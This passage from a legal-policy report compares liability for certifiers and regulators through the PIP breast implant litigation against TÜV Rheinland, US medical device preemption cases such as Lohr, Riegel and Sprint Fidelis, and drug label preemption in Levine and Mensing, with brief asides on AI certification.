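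But PIP did not falsify its records of NuSil gel purchases. The purchases fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, a year in which PIP made about 20,000 of the implants. In November 2004, TÜV Rheinland's auditors spent three days at PIP and checked its purchasing department. Some of them later told criminal investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit.

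TÜV Rheinland answered that the gap was much harder to spot than it looks in hindsight. PIP bought many materials, including seven other NuSil gels. An auditor would have had to isolate one gel, calculate how much the implants needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. The company also argued that injuries did not point to a problem, because the reported rupture rate was about 0.04 per cent between 2002 and 2007, in line with other makers' implants. These arguments would be persuasive if PIP had bought slightly too little gel, but they are weaker for a year in which it bought none.

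Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French subsidiary had also seen repeated problems with sterilisation and with PIP's handling of complaints, according to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023). They played these problems down and recommended keeping the certificate. The subsidiary had grown steadily closer to PIP and managed the commercial side of the relationship, including the certifier's fee.

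### An insurer that covered only France

French law required makers of medical devices to insure themselves against injury claims. Several insurers rejected PIP, so in 2005 a French public body ordered AGF, which later became part of Allianz, to cover it. The policy applied only to harm that occurred in France or its overseas territories.

The cover was small even there. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek delivered on 6 February 2020*, it paid at most €3 million for a series of related injuries and €10 million in any year. Spread over 300,000 operations, the annual maximum would have come to about €33 per operation.

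Allianz tried to have the policy annulled, saying that PIP had deceived it too. A court in Toulon refused, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. An appeal court later held that Allianz must compensate 29 patients, but the newspaper reported that the court rejected two other patients' claims because their operations had taken place in Italy and Canada.

A German woman who had received her implants in Germany in 2006 and had them replaced in 2012 challenged the clause's territorial limit. She argued that it indirectly discriminated against people from other member states. In *TÜV Rheinland and Allianz* (C-581/18), decided in June 2020, the Court of Justice held that EU law's ban on such discrimination did not apply.

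The ban covers only situations that EU law governs, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *TUV Rheinland LGA Products and Allianz IARD* (2020) explains why this case was not one of them. No EU rule required device makers to have liability insurance or specified what a policy should cover. The claimant had not travelled to another country for treatment, and the contract was between two French companies. The implants had crossed borders freely, but the dispute was about the harm they did, not trade in them.

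The judges decided only that this rule of EU law could not remove the clause, not that the clause was fair. Their ruling blocked the most obvious way for women treated outside France to claim from PIP's insurer. EU law had allowed PIP's implants to circulate throughout Europe without requiring its insurance to cover them wherever they went. But it did require notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state took on their liability or did the inspections itself. The certifier was therefore the more promising defendant for most of PIP's foreign victims.

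### *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court thought that certification served to get products onto the market, not to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

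Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the rules required. In February 2017 the EU judges held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But it must be alert, and if evidence suggests that a device may not comply, it must take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations. Otherwise its discretion would be unlimited, and it could ignore the problems it was meant to find.

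The judges also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that the certifier's involvement was meant to protect patients. This did not give patients an automatic right to compensation, because the directive did not mention one. National law would determine when a careless certifier had to pay.

The Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's appeal in June 2017 because the lower courts had found nothing that should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. In 2020 the same court accepted in another case that a notified body can be liable to patients under German law.

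### The French judgments

French courts had the criminal investigators' evidence about the gel purchases, which eventually led them to the opposite result. Women who joined the early cases had to wait through several reversals.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland liable; €3,400 provisionally for each of 1,700 women |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No fault; the women must repay the money |
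| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | Liable in a second case; €3,000 provisionally for each of about 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 decision overturned; new hearing in Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | 2017 finding of liability upheld for 13,456 women |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | Liable in the first case, but only from September 2006 |
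| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault confirmed; some questions of damages sent to Lyon |

According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV Rheinland paid €5.8 million under the first judgment before the Aix judges cleared it. The Cour de cassation applied *Schmitt* and overturned the Aix decision. Jones Day (2019) explains that the certifier's French subsidiary had said it checked PIP's raw material records, so it should have investigated further.

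In the second case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence ruled 6,205 claims inadmissible because the documents did not establish that the claimant had the certified implant model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The €3,000 payments described in DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) would total about €40 million for the remaining 13,456 women.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, care and vigilance. It agreed that the missing gel purchases were an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. The Aix judges had found that such a visit would have uncovered the fraud, since employees hid the gel only when they expected an audit. But they had also held the certifier responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began, so the Cour de cassation sent the damages in that case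 to the Lyon appeal court.

It left the awards to women in the Paris case in place. Most could claim €3,000 for the anxiety of living with the implants and another €3,000 for discovering that PIP had defrauded them, both as advances on a final sum. They did not have to prove their anxiety with individual medical records.

Women outside the European Union could also claim against TÜV Rheinland, including women in Venezuela, who could not have recovered from PIP's insurer. TÜV Rheinland had argued that the CE mark governs sales only within Europe, and that foreign authorities make their own decisions. The judges replied that the mark inspires confidence elsewhere too, and that health authorities in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico had acted on the French warning about PIP. An earlier suspension of the certificate would therefore have stopped sales there.

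Full compensation is much larger than the advances. In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each, averaging €16,555 (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). The Cour de cassation held again in January and June 2024 that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

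TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that the criminal courts recognised the company as a victim of PIP's fraud. That is true, but it does not answer the civil claims, because the certifier was careless in failing to notice the fraud.

### How liability affects certifiers

In the PIP litigation, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, became the main source of compensation for women whom neither the manufacturer nor its insurer would pay. This was possible because TÜV Rheinland was a private company with money and lacked the FAA's immunity. The Grenfell claimants had other defendants to pursue and did not sue the BBA.

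Liability should also encourage certifiers to inspect manufacturers more carefully. A notified body that might have to compensate thousands of patients has a reason to risk annoying the manufacturers that pay its fees.

The practical effect of this is uncertain. European notified bodies now make unannounced visits, but regulators deserve much of the credit. In September 2013, two months before the first Toulon judgment, a European Commission recommendation, reproduced by Lexaris, set benchmarks for unannounced audits. Later legislation made such audits compulsory.

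The rule in *Schmitt* could discourage some checks, because a notified body is liable if it ignores evidence of a problem but has no general duty to look through the records where that evidence might be. The German courts proceeded on the basis that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records, and Schmitt lost. The French courts found that TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department, and the company had to pay. A cautious certifier might conclude that it is safer not to inspect the records. California's Senate staff worried that the first version of SB 813 could have the same effect on companies using certified AI. Rules can reduce the problem by specifying the checks a certifier must make, so that skipping one is itself a breach.

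#### The risk that certifiers will leave the market

A certifier earns a fee for each assessment, while the harm from a bad product grows with every sale. In 2018 a lawyer for PIP victims estimated that 400,000 women could claim €15,000 each, or €6 billion in all (Le Quotidien du Médecin). He had an interest in a high figure, and the courts have awarded far less so far. But a certifier that saw even a small chance of owing that much would have to charge much more, refuse risky clients or stop certifying.

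Ireland recognised the danger and, in *Schmitt*, asked the judges to limit the effect of their ruling on past cases if they decided that certifiers had direct and unrestricted liability to patients. The judges did not need to consider this request, because they left liability to national law.

Europe later ran short of notified bodies for medical devices. The French government, in an answer published by the National Assembly, attributed the strain to stricter regulation and a growing number of applications, not to lawsuits. TÜV Rheinland still certifies medical devices. This is some evidence that certifiers did not leave the market en masse, but fear of liability may still have kept new ones from entering.

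In the French cases, TÜV Rheinland had to pay because it missed a warning sign in records its auditors had checked, not merely because it had certified a dangerous implant. A careful certifier can therefore avoid most liability of this kind, and it can insure against some of the rest. A cap on damages would make insurance easier to get, but a low cap would leave victims with little, as PIP's own insurance policy did. Losing a few certifiers would matter more in a small field such as AI auditing.

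## Medical devices: the same injury with and without federal approval

In the United States, the FDA itself reviews the riskiest medical devices, and its approval can stop patients from suing the manufacturer. Heart devices made by Medtronic injured Lora Lohr and Charles Riegel. Lohr could sue over the design of her device, but Riegel could not sue over the design of his because the FDA had examined it far more carefully.

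### Premarket approval and 510(k) clearance

Before 1976, companies could sell a new device in most of the United States without anyone's approval. About 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device introduced in 1970, and by mid-1975 investigators had linked it to 16 deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which divide devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I and powered wheelchairs in Class II. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could cause serious harm, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves.

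A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval (PMA). According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the manufacturer must submit the device's known studies, a full description of its design and manufacture, and the proposed label. The FDA then weighs the likely benefits against the likely harm. It can accept a very dangerous device if the alternatives are worse. For example, it once allowed a heart pump for children although fewer than half of those using it survived. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety.

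Most devices avoid this review. Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market. To keep their makers from having a monopoly, it also let manufacturers sell a new device through 510(k) clearance, which only requires them to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already sold. If the older device was dangerous, the new one can be just as dangerous and still pass. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), Justice Stevens cited evidence from 1987 that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval (PMA) application and 20 hours on each 510(k) notification.

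Between 2008 and 2017 the FDA cleared 28,246 devices through 510(k) and approved 310 through the stricter PMA process, according to *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*. By the end of 2019, manufacturers had recalled 27.1 per cent of the approved devices and 10.7 per cent of the cleared ones. The most serious class of recall affected 5.2 per cent of approved devices and 0.8 per cent of cleared ones. Approved devices therefore often turn out to have faults, although the figures are not evidence that stricter review makes devices worse, because PMA devices are riskier to begin with.

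The evidence behind an approval also varies. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found that only 36 per cent of the main trials supporting new high-risk heart devices between 2005 and 2020 randomly assigned patients to treatments.

### *Lohr*: clearance leaves the patient's claim intact

The 1976 law contains a preemption clause that bars states from adopting or keeping any requirement related to a medical device's safety or effectiveness that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement for that device. The clause does not mention lawsuits. To decide whether it bars one, a court must ask whether the FDA imposed a requirement on the particular device and whether a duty under state injury law also counts as a requirement.

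Lohr received a Medtronic pacemaker in 1987. Three years later it failed and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought the likely cause was a defect in the lead, the wire that carries electrical signals to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead through 510(k) in 1982. In its letter, the agency told Medtronic that clearance did not "denote official FDA approval" and that it would be misleading to suggest otherwise.

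The justices allowed Lohr's design claim. They reasoned that 510(k) review is about equivalence, not safety, so the FDA had never required the lead to have any particular design. A jury could therefore find the design defective without contradicting a federal decision. A majority of the justices also allowed her manufacturing and warning claims, because the federal rules on those subjects applied to devices in general.

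The justices disagreed about whether a jury's verdict could ever conflict with the clause. Justice Breyer imagined a federal rule requiring a two-inch wire in hearing aids. A state agency plainly could not require a one-inch wire instead, and Breyer saw no reason why a jury should be able to do so by holding the manufacturer liable for using the longer one. Four other justices agreed that duties under injury law could be "requirements", so a majority was ready to apply the clause once the FDA had set specific requirements for a device.

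### *Riegel*: approval removes it

In 1996 a surgeon used a Medtronic balloon catheter to open Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. The label warned against using it in arteries as diseased as his, and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The surgeon inflated it to ten, and on the fifth inflation it burst. Riegel survived after emergency bypass surgery, but his family said he had permanent disabilities (MPR News, *Supreme Court rules in Medtronic's favor*, 2008). He died in 2004.

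The justices held, by eight votes to one, that the catheter's premarket approval barred the Riegels' claims that its design and label were defective. Justice Scalia wrote that premarket approval, unlike 510(k) clearance, "is federal safety review". The FDA had judged this catheter safe enough and required Medtronic to make it almost exactly as approved, but New York's injury law would have required something different.

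Scalia also argued that juries are poorly placed to revise the FDA's judgement. A jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients whom the design helped are not in court. Suppose an approved catheter saves 100 lives in every 10,000 operations and causes five deaths, while a less dangerous one would save 80 and cause one. The approved catheter saves more lives on balance, 95 against 79, but the jury would be hearing a case brought by the family of one of the five patients it killed.

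This is a good argument for caution, though it understates what juries hear. Jurors applying the risk-utility test must also consider a design's benefits, and the manufacturer can call experts to describe the patients the device saved. A jury may also know more than the FDA did, because a trial takes place after the device has failed.

#### Stevens and Ginsburg on what Congress intended

Stevens agreed with the result but not with this account of the law's purpose. He found no evidence that Congress in 1976 thought lawsuits were holding back new devices. In his view, the text of the clause covered more than Congress had foreseen.

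Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, thought Congress had been worried about state regulators. California had set up its own premarket approval scheme for devices in 1970, and the clause let the FDA control such schemes. More than 500 Dalkon Shield lawsuits were pending by early 1976, yet nobody in Congress had proposed to end such claims. The law also gave injured patients no federal compensation to replace them. New drugs had needed FDA approval since 1938, and drug makers had faced lawsuits throughout that time.

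Ginsburg would still have let manufacturers use FDA approval in their defence. They could have shown it to the jury as evidence of care, or argued that a particular claim conflicted with a specific FDA decision. The FDA had long regarded lawsuits as a separate layer of protection, but it changed its position before *Riegel* and supported Medtronic.

Scalia's reading of the word "requirement" is plausible, and Ginsburg's history is hard to rebut. Together they show how a clause that Congress probably aimed at state agencies came to protect device manufacturers from patients' lawsuits 32 years later.

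The decision also goes further than Geistfeld's view that courts should defer to choices a regulator actually made. An approved device is protected even if nobody at the FDA considered the fault that injured the patient. Ginsburg noted that the justices had not decided what happens when evidence of a defect emerges only after approval.

### Parallel claims

After *Riegel*, a state may still award damages when the manufacturer broke a federal requirement, because the state's duty is then "parallel" to the federal one and adds nothing to it. A manufacturer that departs from the approved design therefore loses the protection of approval.

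A second rule makes this exception much narrower. Only the federal government may enforce the device law, and in *Buckman* (2001) the Supreme Court barred claims that a company had defrauded the FDA. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit wrote in *In re Medtronic, Inc., Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (2010) that the two rules leave a "narrow gap" for patients' claims. A patient must sue over conduct that violates federal law, but base the claim on a duty that state law imposes independently, such as the duty to manufacture products carefully.

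Lawyers in that case gave the example of a device that the FDA approves with parts to be welded at 400 degrees. If the factory welds them at 300 degrees, a patient hurt by a broken weld can sue for careless manufacturing. If the factory welds them at 400 degrees and a weld breaks anyway, the patient cannot argue that the company should have chosen a stronger method.

| What the patient alleges about a PMA device | Usual result |
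|---|---|
| The approved design was too dangerous | Barred |
| The approved warning was too weak | Barred |
| The manufacturer departed from the approved specification | Allowed, if the patient can identify the departure |
| The manufacturer did not report failures to the FDA | Courts disagree |

Patients have difficulty identifying a departure from what the FDA approved because the agency keeps manufacturing details confidential. A patient may know that a weld broke but not what welding temperature the FDA approved.

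### The Sprint Fidelis leads

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and shocks the heart when the rhythm becomes dangerous. The Sprint Fidelis was a thin Medtronic lead that connected the defibrillator to the heart. Both it and Lohr's lead were Class III devices, but only the Sprint Fidelis had premarket approval.

Medtronic obtained approval for the Fidelis lead as a change to an older product. The FDA had approved Medtronic's Transvene lead in December 1993 and then a series of thinner leads as supplements, which are applications to modify an approved device. It approved the Fidelis the same way in June 2004. According to Maisel's *Semper Fidelis*, the agency relied on laboratory tests and had no data from human patients. Doctors liked the lead because it was thin and easy to implant, and over the next three years they used it with 90 per cent of Medtronic's defibrillators.

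Some of the leads fractured, which can make a defibrillator shock a healthy heart repeatedly or fail to shock one that needs it. Robert Hauser, a cardiologist in Minneapolis, and his colleagues reported that the Fidelis was more likely to break than other leads, and warned Medtronic and the FDA. The patients who later sued alleged that Medtronic had suggested to doctors that poor surgical technique might be to blame. They also alleged that in May 2007 the company had asked the FDA to approve a modified lead without mentioning the high failure rate. The FDA approved the change in July, and Medtronic kept selling leads it had already made.

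Medtronic recalled the Fidelis on 15 October 2007. By then, surgeons had implanted about 268,000 worldwide, including 172,000 in the United States, according to the FDA's *Medtronic Recalls Sprint Fidelis Cardiac Leads*. The agency later categorised the cause as "Device Design".

Medtronic reported 665 confirmed fractures in its Fidelis leads, and five deaths in which a fracture may have played a part, in a letter to doctors titled *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007). About 97.7 per cent of Fidelis leads were still working after 30 months, compared with 99.1 per cent of an older Medtronic lead. The difference was not yet statistically significant. If it was real and applied to every lead, it would mean about 3,750 extra failures within 30 months of implantation.

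For most patients, removal was more dangerous than waiting. In published studies, the rate of major complications from extracting a lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.3 per cent, so Medtronic advised doctors to leave working leads in place. The Star Tribune's *Medtronic settles suits for $268M* (2010) reports that the company later linked 13 deaths to the Fidelis, four of them from removal surgery. The true number is uncertain because many defibrillator patients die of heart disease anyway. The one comparative study cited in *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* found no difference in survival between patients with the Fidelis and those with the older lead.

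Patients who survive a device malfunction can still be harmed. Liz Fossum, a Minnesota patient, received 54 shocks from her defibrillator after her lead malfunctioned. She had the lead removed but told the newspaper that she still feared the next shock.

#### Dismissal and settlement

Thousands of patients sued. In January 2009 Richard Kyle, a federal judge in Minnesota, dismissed about 1,200 consolidated cases, according to MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009). The patients appealed, arguing among other things that Medtronic had lost its protection when it recalled the leads.

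The Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 15 October 2010, three years after the recall. It treated the supplement as equal to an original approval, because the FDA applies the same legal standard to both. The design claims therefore challenged the agency's weighing of risks and benefits. The judges also rejected the claim that Medtronic should have stopped selling the old leads once it had approval for the modified version. The FDA had not forbidden those sales, so a state could not forbid them either.

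Judge Melloy dissented on the manufacturing claims. The patients had asked the FDA for the approved specifications and received copies with the important parts blacked out. Melloy objected to dismissing their claims for failing to cite a document that only Medtronic and the FDA had. The majority rejected this argument because the patients had claimed that every Fidelis lead was defective, not that theirs differed from the approved specifications, and because their lawyers had earlier said they needed no documents. It accepted that the argument could have considerable force in another case.

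The ruling would have left most of the patients with much less to bargain with, but they had already settled. Their lawyers had signed a settlement dated 8 October, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *In re Medtronic, Inc. Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation*, and Medtronic (2010) announced it on 14 October, the day before the ruling. The company agreed to pay $268 million and did not admit liability. Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Pays $268M to Settle Faulty Device Suits* reports 8,100 plaintiffs, which works out to about $33,000 each, including their lawyers' fees.

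In 2007, before *Riegel*, Medtronic paid $114 million to settle about 2,700 lawsuits over another recalled line of defibrillators, or roughly $42,000 each. The injuries differed, so the gap between the two averages is weak evidence of how much *Riegel* reduced the Fidelis patients' settlements. Medtronic evidently still saw enough risk in the Fidelis appeals to pay a substantial sum, but later patients with approved devices could not count on the same legal uncertainty to help them get a settlement.

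### How devices change after approval

The Fidelis was typical in reaching patients through a supplement to an earlier approval. *FDA approval of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) examined every pacemaker, defibrillator and similar heart device in the FDA's approval records from 1979 to 2012. It found 77 original approvals and 5,829 supplements, with a median of 50 supplements for each original. More than a third of the supplements changed the device's design.

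Few of these changes needed new evidence from patients. Rome and his colleagues examined 64 supplements from 2010 to 2012 in a category that often involves significant redesign, the same one the FDA had used for the Fidelis. Only 15 included new clinical data. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* (Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly 10,800 supplements to devices of all kinds and found that just 1.2 per cent belonged to the one category that requires clinical data.

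Supplements let manufacturers improve devices without repeating years of trials, and many concern only factory procedures. But a long series of small changes can produce a device very different from the one the FDA first examined. Boeing similarly obtained approval for the 737 MAX as an amendment to a design from the 1960s.

Dubin and colleagues also found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28 per cent higher risk of recall. This does not prove that the changes caused the recalls, since a widely used device may attract both more changes and more scrutiny. The finding still weakens the reasoning in *Riegel*. Scalia justified preemption by citing the rigour of a review that took 1,200 hours on average, but courts give the same protection to a redesign that the FDA approved without any testing in patients.

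### Two metal-on-metal hips

The ASR, from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, and the Birmingham hip, from the British company Smith & Nephew, are hip implants that allow a rough comparison of the two routes. In both, a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Friction can release cobalt and chromium particles that damage the surrounding tissue, and the patient may then need revision surgery to replace the implant.

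The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a total hip replacement, through 510(k) in 2005 without a clinical trial. Researchers later traced its chain of "equivalent" devices back through 95 earlier products. DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide, about 37,000 of them in the United States. The joint registry for England and Wales showed that about 13 per cent of the total replacements needed revision within five years. In an internal analysis that became public in court, Johnson & Johnson estimated that nearly 40 per cent would need revision within five years.

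Because the ASR had only 510(k) clearance, patients could challenge its design before a jury. In March 2013 a Los Angeles jury awarded a retired prison guard $8.3 million, and the following month a Chicago jury found for DePuy. In November the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to roughly 8,000 American patients who had already had the implant removed. The standard payment was $250,000 before lawyers' fees.

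The Birmingham hip is a resurfacing implant, which caps the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. The FDA gave it premarket approval in May 2006, relying largely on the results of 2,385 operations by one English surgeon. In Australia's joint registry, about 4 per cent needed revision surgery within five years and about 7 per cent within ten. Women and people with small hip joints did much worse. In 2015 the manufacturer, Smith & Nephew, withdrew the smaller sizes and advised surgeons not to use the implant in women.

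Several hundred patients sued in American courts. In 2018 the federal judge in Maryland handling their cases held that federal law preempted many of the claims, including challenges to the approved design. She let others proceed, such as claims that the company had made misleading statements about the implant. Smith & Nephew has announced no settlement on the scale of DePuy's.

| | DePuy ASR XL | Birmingham hip |
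|---|---|---|
| Route to the US market | 510(k), 2005 | PMA, 2006 |
| Revised within five years | About 13% (England and Wales) | About 4% (Australia) |
| Withdrawal | All sizes, 2010 | Smaller sizes, 2015 |
| Could a US jury judge the design? | Yes | No |
| Main US settlement | About $2.5 billion for some 8,000 patients | None of comparable size |

The two cases differ in more than federal approval. The ASR failed about three times as often, so DePuy would have faced more claims and larger payments under any legal rule. The operations also differ, and surgeons tend to choose resurfacing for younger, more active patients. DePuy's internal documents gave it another reason to settle.

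The stricter review may explain part of the difference in failure rates. DePuy also made a resurfacing version of the ASR, which needed premarket approval in the United States. In 2009 the FDA refused to approve it, while the total replacement, which used a similar metal cup, remained on sale through 510(k). Premarket approval therefore protected American patients from one version of a bad hip implant. A patient can reasonably prefer a safer device to a more dangerous one, even if only the more dangerous one comes with a right to sue over its design. But the minority whom the safer device still injures are left without that right.

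A Pennsylvania case shows the effect of the regulatory route more clearly. Walter Shuker's surgeon gave him a Smith & Nephew hip in 2009. The FDA had cleared most of its parts through 510(k) but had approved the cup's metal lining through a supplement to the Birmingham hip's PMA. Shuker blamed the lining. In 2018 the appeals court that had decided *Sikkelee* held that he could not challenge the lining's design, even though the surgeon had used it with parts the FDA had not approved it for. If the lining had also been cleared through 510(k), the clause would not have barred that claim.

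### Attempts to change *Riegel*

Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to reverse *Riegel* within months of the decision and another in 2009, but neither passed. A similar proposal in 2017, prompted by injuries from a contraceptive implant, also failed. The Supreme Court has not narrowed the decision.

Lower courts have made the parallel claim somewhat easier to bring. In December 2010, two months after the Fidelis ruling, the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed a woman with a failed hip implant to sue before she had seen the device's confidential specifications. In 2013 the appeals court for the western states let a man paralysed after treatment with a Medtronic pain pump claim that the company had failed to report known dangers to the FDA. That decision rested on Arizona law, but in 2018 Arizona's supreme court held that the state imposed no such duty. The appeals court in Atlanta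 rejected a failure-to-report claim over the Birmingham hip, but let the patient argue that his implant departed from the approved specification. A patient's rights can therefore depend on where they live as well as on how the FDA reviewed the device.

In response to the failures of metal-on-metal hips, the FDA has required premarket approval for all total hip replacements of that type since 2016. This makes another failure like the ASR's less likely, but it also means that if an approved hip of this type fails, patients will not have the design claims that ASR patients had.

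### Who pays when the claim is barred

If a device fails and the patient cannot sue the manufacturer, somebody still has to pay for the hospital, the replacement and the lost wages. The patient can sue a surgeon who was careless, as Riegel's may have been, but not one who correctly implanted a lead that later broke. The FDA can order a manufacturer to repair or replace a device or refund its price, but not to compensate patients for injuries. Stevens noted in *Lohr* that the agency rarely used this power.

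Health insurers and public programmes pay much of the medical bill when a device fails. In 2017 the US health department's inspector general estimated that Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, had spent $1.5 billion over ten years on patients who needed replacements for seven types of faulty heart device. About 73,000 patients were affected, and their own share of the bills came to another $140 million. These figures exclude private insurers' spending and patients' lost earnings and pain.

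When patients can sue, insurers can recover some of this money from the manufacturer. Health insurers and other payers joined the Fidelis litigation as plaintiffs, according to the list of lawyers in *In re Medtronic, Inc. Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2009). Under the settlement, Medtronic paid nothing extra for the payers' costs, and patients had to repay their insurers, Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) out of their own shares. A patient with large hospital bills could therefore keep little of their payment.

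## Approved drugs: preempted claims and Michigan's immunity law

The FDA reviews new drugs at least as strictly as high-risk medical devices, but its approval protects drug makers much less than device makers. The preemption clause that defeated Charles Riegel's claims covers only devices. Apart from a special scheme for vaccines, Congress has never enacted a similar clause for prescription drugs. A drug company that wants a court to dismiss a patient's claim must therefore show that state law conflicts with federal law. It usually argues that state law required a stronger warning and federal law prohibited it from giving one.

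Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on which company made the drug. The company that develops a drug sells it under a brand name and writes the label. When its patents expire, other companies can sell generic copies, which now fill about nine in ten American prescriptions. A brand-name manufacturer can usually strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, but a generic manufacturer cannot.

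### Diana Levine and the brand-name label

On 7 April 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine. The first injections did not help, so she returned later that day. A physician assistant then gave her Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, by IV push, a method meant to inject the drug directly into a vein. Some of the Phenergan entered an artery, where it causes gangrene. Surgeons amputated Levine's right hand and then her forearm, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009).

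Phenergan's label warned that injection into an artery could lead to amputation. It also advised that injecting through the tubing of a working drip was usually preferable, but had no specific warning about IV push. A drip almost eliminates the danger because it starts with salt water, which will not flow properly if the needle has missed the vein. Levine settled with the clinic and sued Wyeth. The jury put her damages at $7.4 million, which the judge reduced to account for the settlement.

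Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved, but six of the nine justices disagreed. An FDA rule lets a manufacturer add or strengthen a warning as soon as it files the change with the agency, which can reject it later. The manufacturer may need new information to make the change, but a new analysis of old reports counts. Levine had evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations.

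Justice Stevens wrote that Wyeth could escape liability only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning, and Wyeth had none. It had proposed different wording in 1988, and the FDA had told it to keep the existing text, but the Vermont courts found that the proposed wording was no stronger.

The three dissenters thought the FDA had already made the decision that the jury was revising. Justice Alito described a 1975 meeting at which officials, aware of five amputations, proposed that Wyeth's drug not be used in a syringe system designed for IV push. The agency and the company agreed on better instructions instead. In 1987 the FDA drafted new warnings and cited an article comparing IV push with a drip. But the trial judge had found no evidence that either the FDA or Wyeth gave the choice between the two methods "more than passing attention".

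Geistfeld's test of what a regulator actually decided can be hard to apply. In *Levine*, the justices had the same correspondence and disagreed about the answer.

### The same drug from another manufacturer

Doctors prescribed Reglan, a drug for digestive problems, to Gladys Mensing in 2001 and Julie Demahy in 2002. Their pharmacists gave them the generic version, metoclopramide, as state laws allow or require. Both women took it for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, an often irreversible nervous system disorder that causes uncontrollable movements. Some studies found the disorder in up to 29 per cent of patients who took the drug for that long, according to the opinion in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), reproduced by FindLaw.

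The label mentioned tardive dyskinesia and stated that nobody had evaluated treatment longer than 12 weeks. The women argued that the label greatly understated the risk. The FDA ordered its strongest type of warning in 2009, after both had been injured.

No jury heard either case, because the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law preempted the claims. Since 1984 generic manufacturers have been able to get approval by showing that their drug is equivalent to the brand-name one, without repeating the clinical trials, but they must use the same safety label. The FDA told the justices that the rule Wyeth could have used lets a generic manufacturer change its label only to match the brand-name label or to follow the agency's instructions. A generic manufacturer also could not send doctors a letter containing a substantial new warning.

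The FDA thought that generic manufacturers should have asked it to strengthen the label for everyone. Justice Thomas assumed that they had this duty but did not think it mattered, because state law required a safer label and a request to the FDA would not have provided one. In his view, the test was whether the company could independently do what state law required. The dissenters would have made the manufacturers show that the FDA would have refused to strengthen the label.

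Thomas acknowledged that the distinction between this case and *Levine* would make little sense to the two women. If their pharmacists had given them Reglan, they could have sued its manufacturer. The ABA Journal's *Patients Injured by Generic Drugs Can’t Sue over Labels, Supreme Court Says* draws the same contrast.

In 2012 the New York Times reported the case of Debbie Schork, a supermarket deli worker in Indiana. A nurse had injected her with promethazine, the generic form of Phenergan, the drug Levine had received. Like Levine, she developed gangrene and lost her hand. Levine won millions of dollars from Wyeth, but a court dismissed Schork's claim against the generic manufacturer.

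The rule has a practical justification. Generic drugs are cheap partly because their manufacturers do not run new trials, and these manufacturers may know little about a drug beyond its label. But the brand-name manufacturer, which knows more, may lose most of its sales to generics or stop selling the drug. Then no company has both the power to strengthen the warning and a strong financial reason to do so.

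Some patients who took a generic drug have instead sued the brand-name manufacturer, arguing that it wrote the label that generic companies had to copy. California's courts allow such claims, and the highest court in Massachusetts allows them if the company was reckless, but most other courts do not. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic manufacturers update their own warnings, which would have removed the basis for *Mensing*, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

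### Karen Bartlett's design claim

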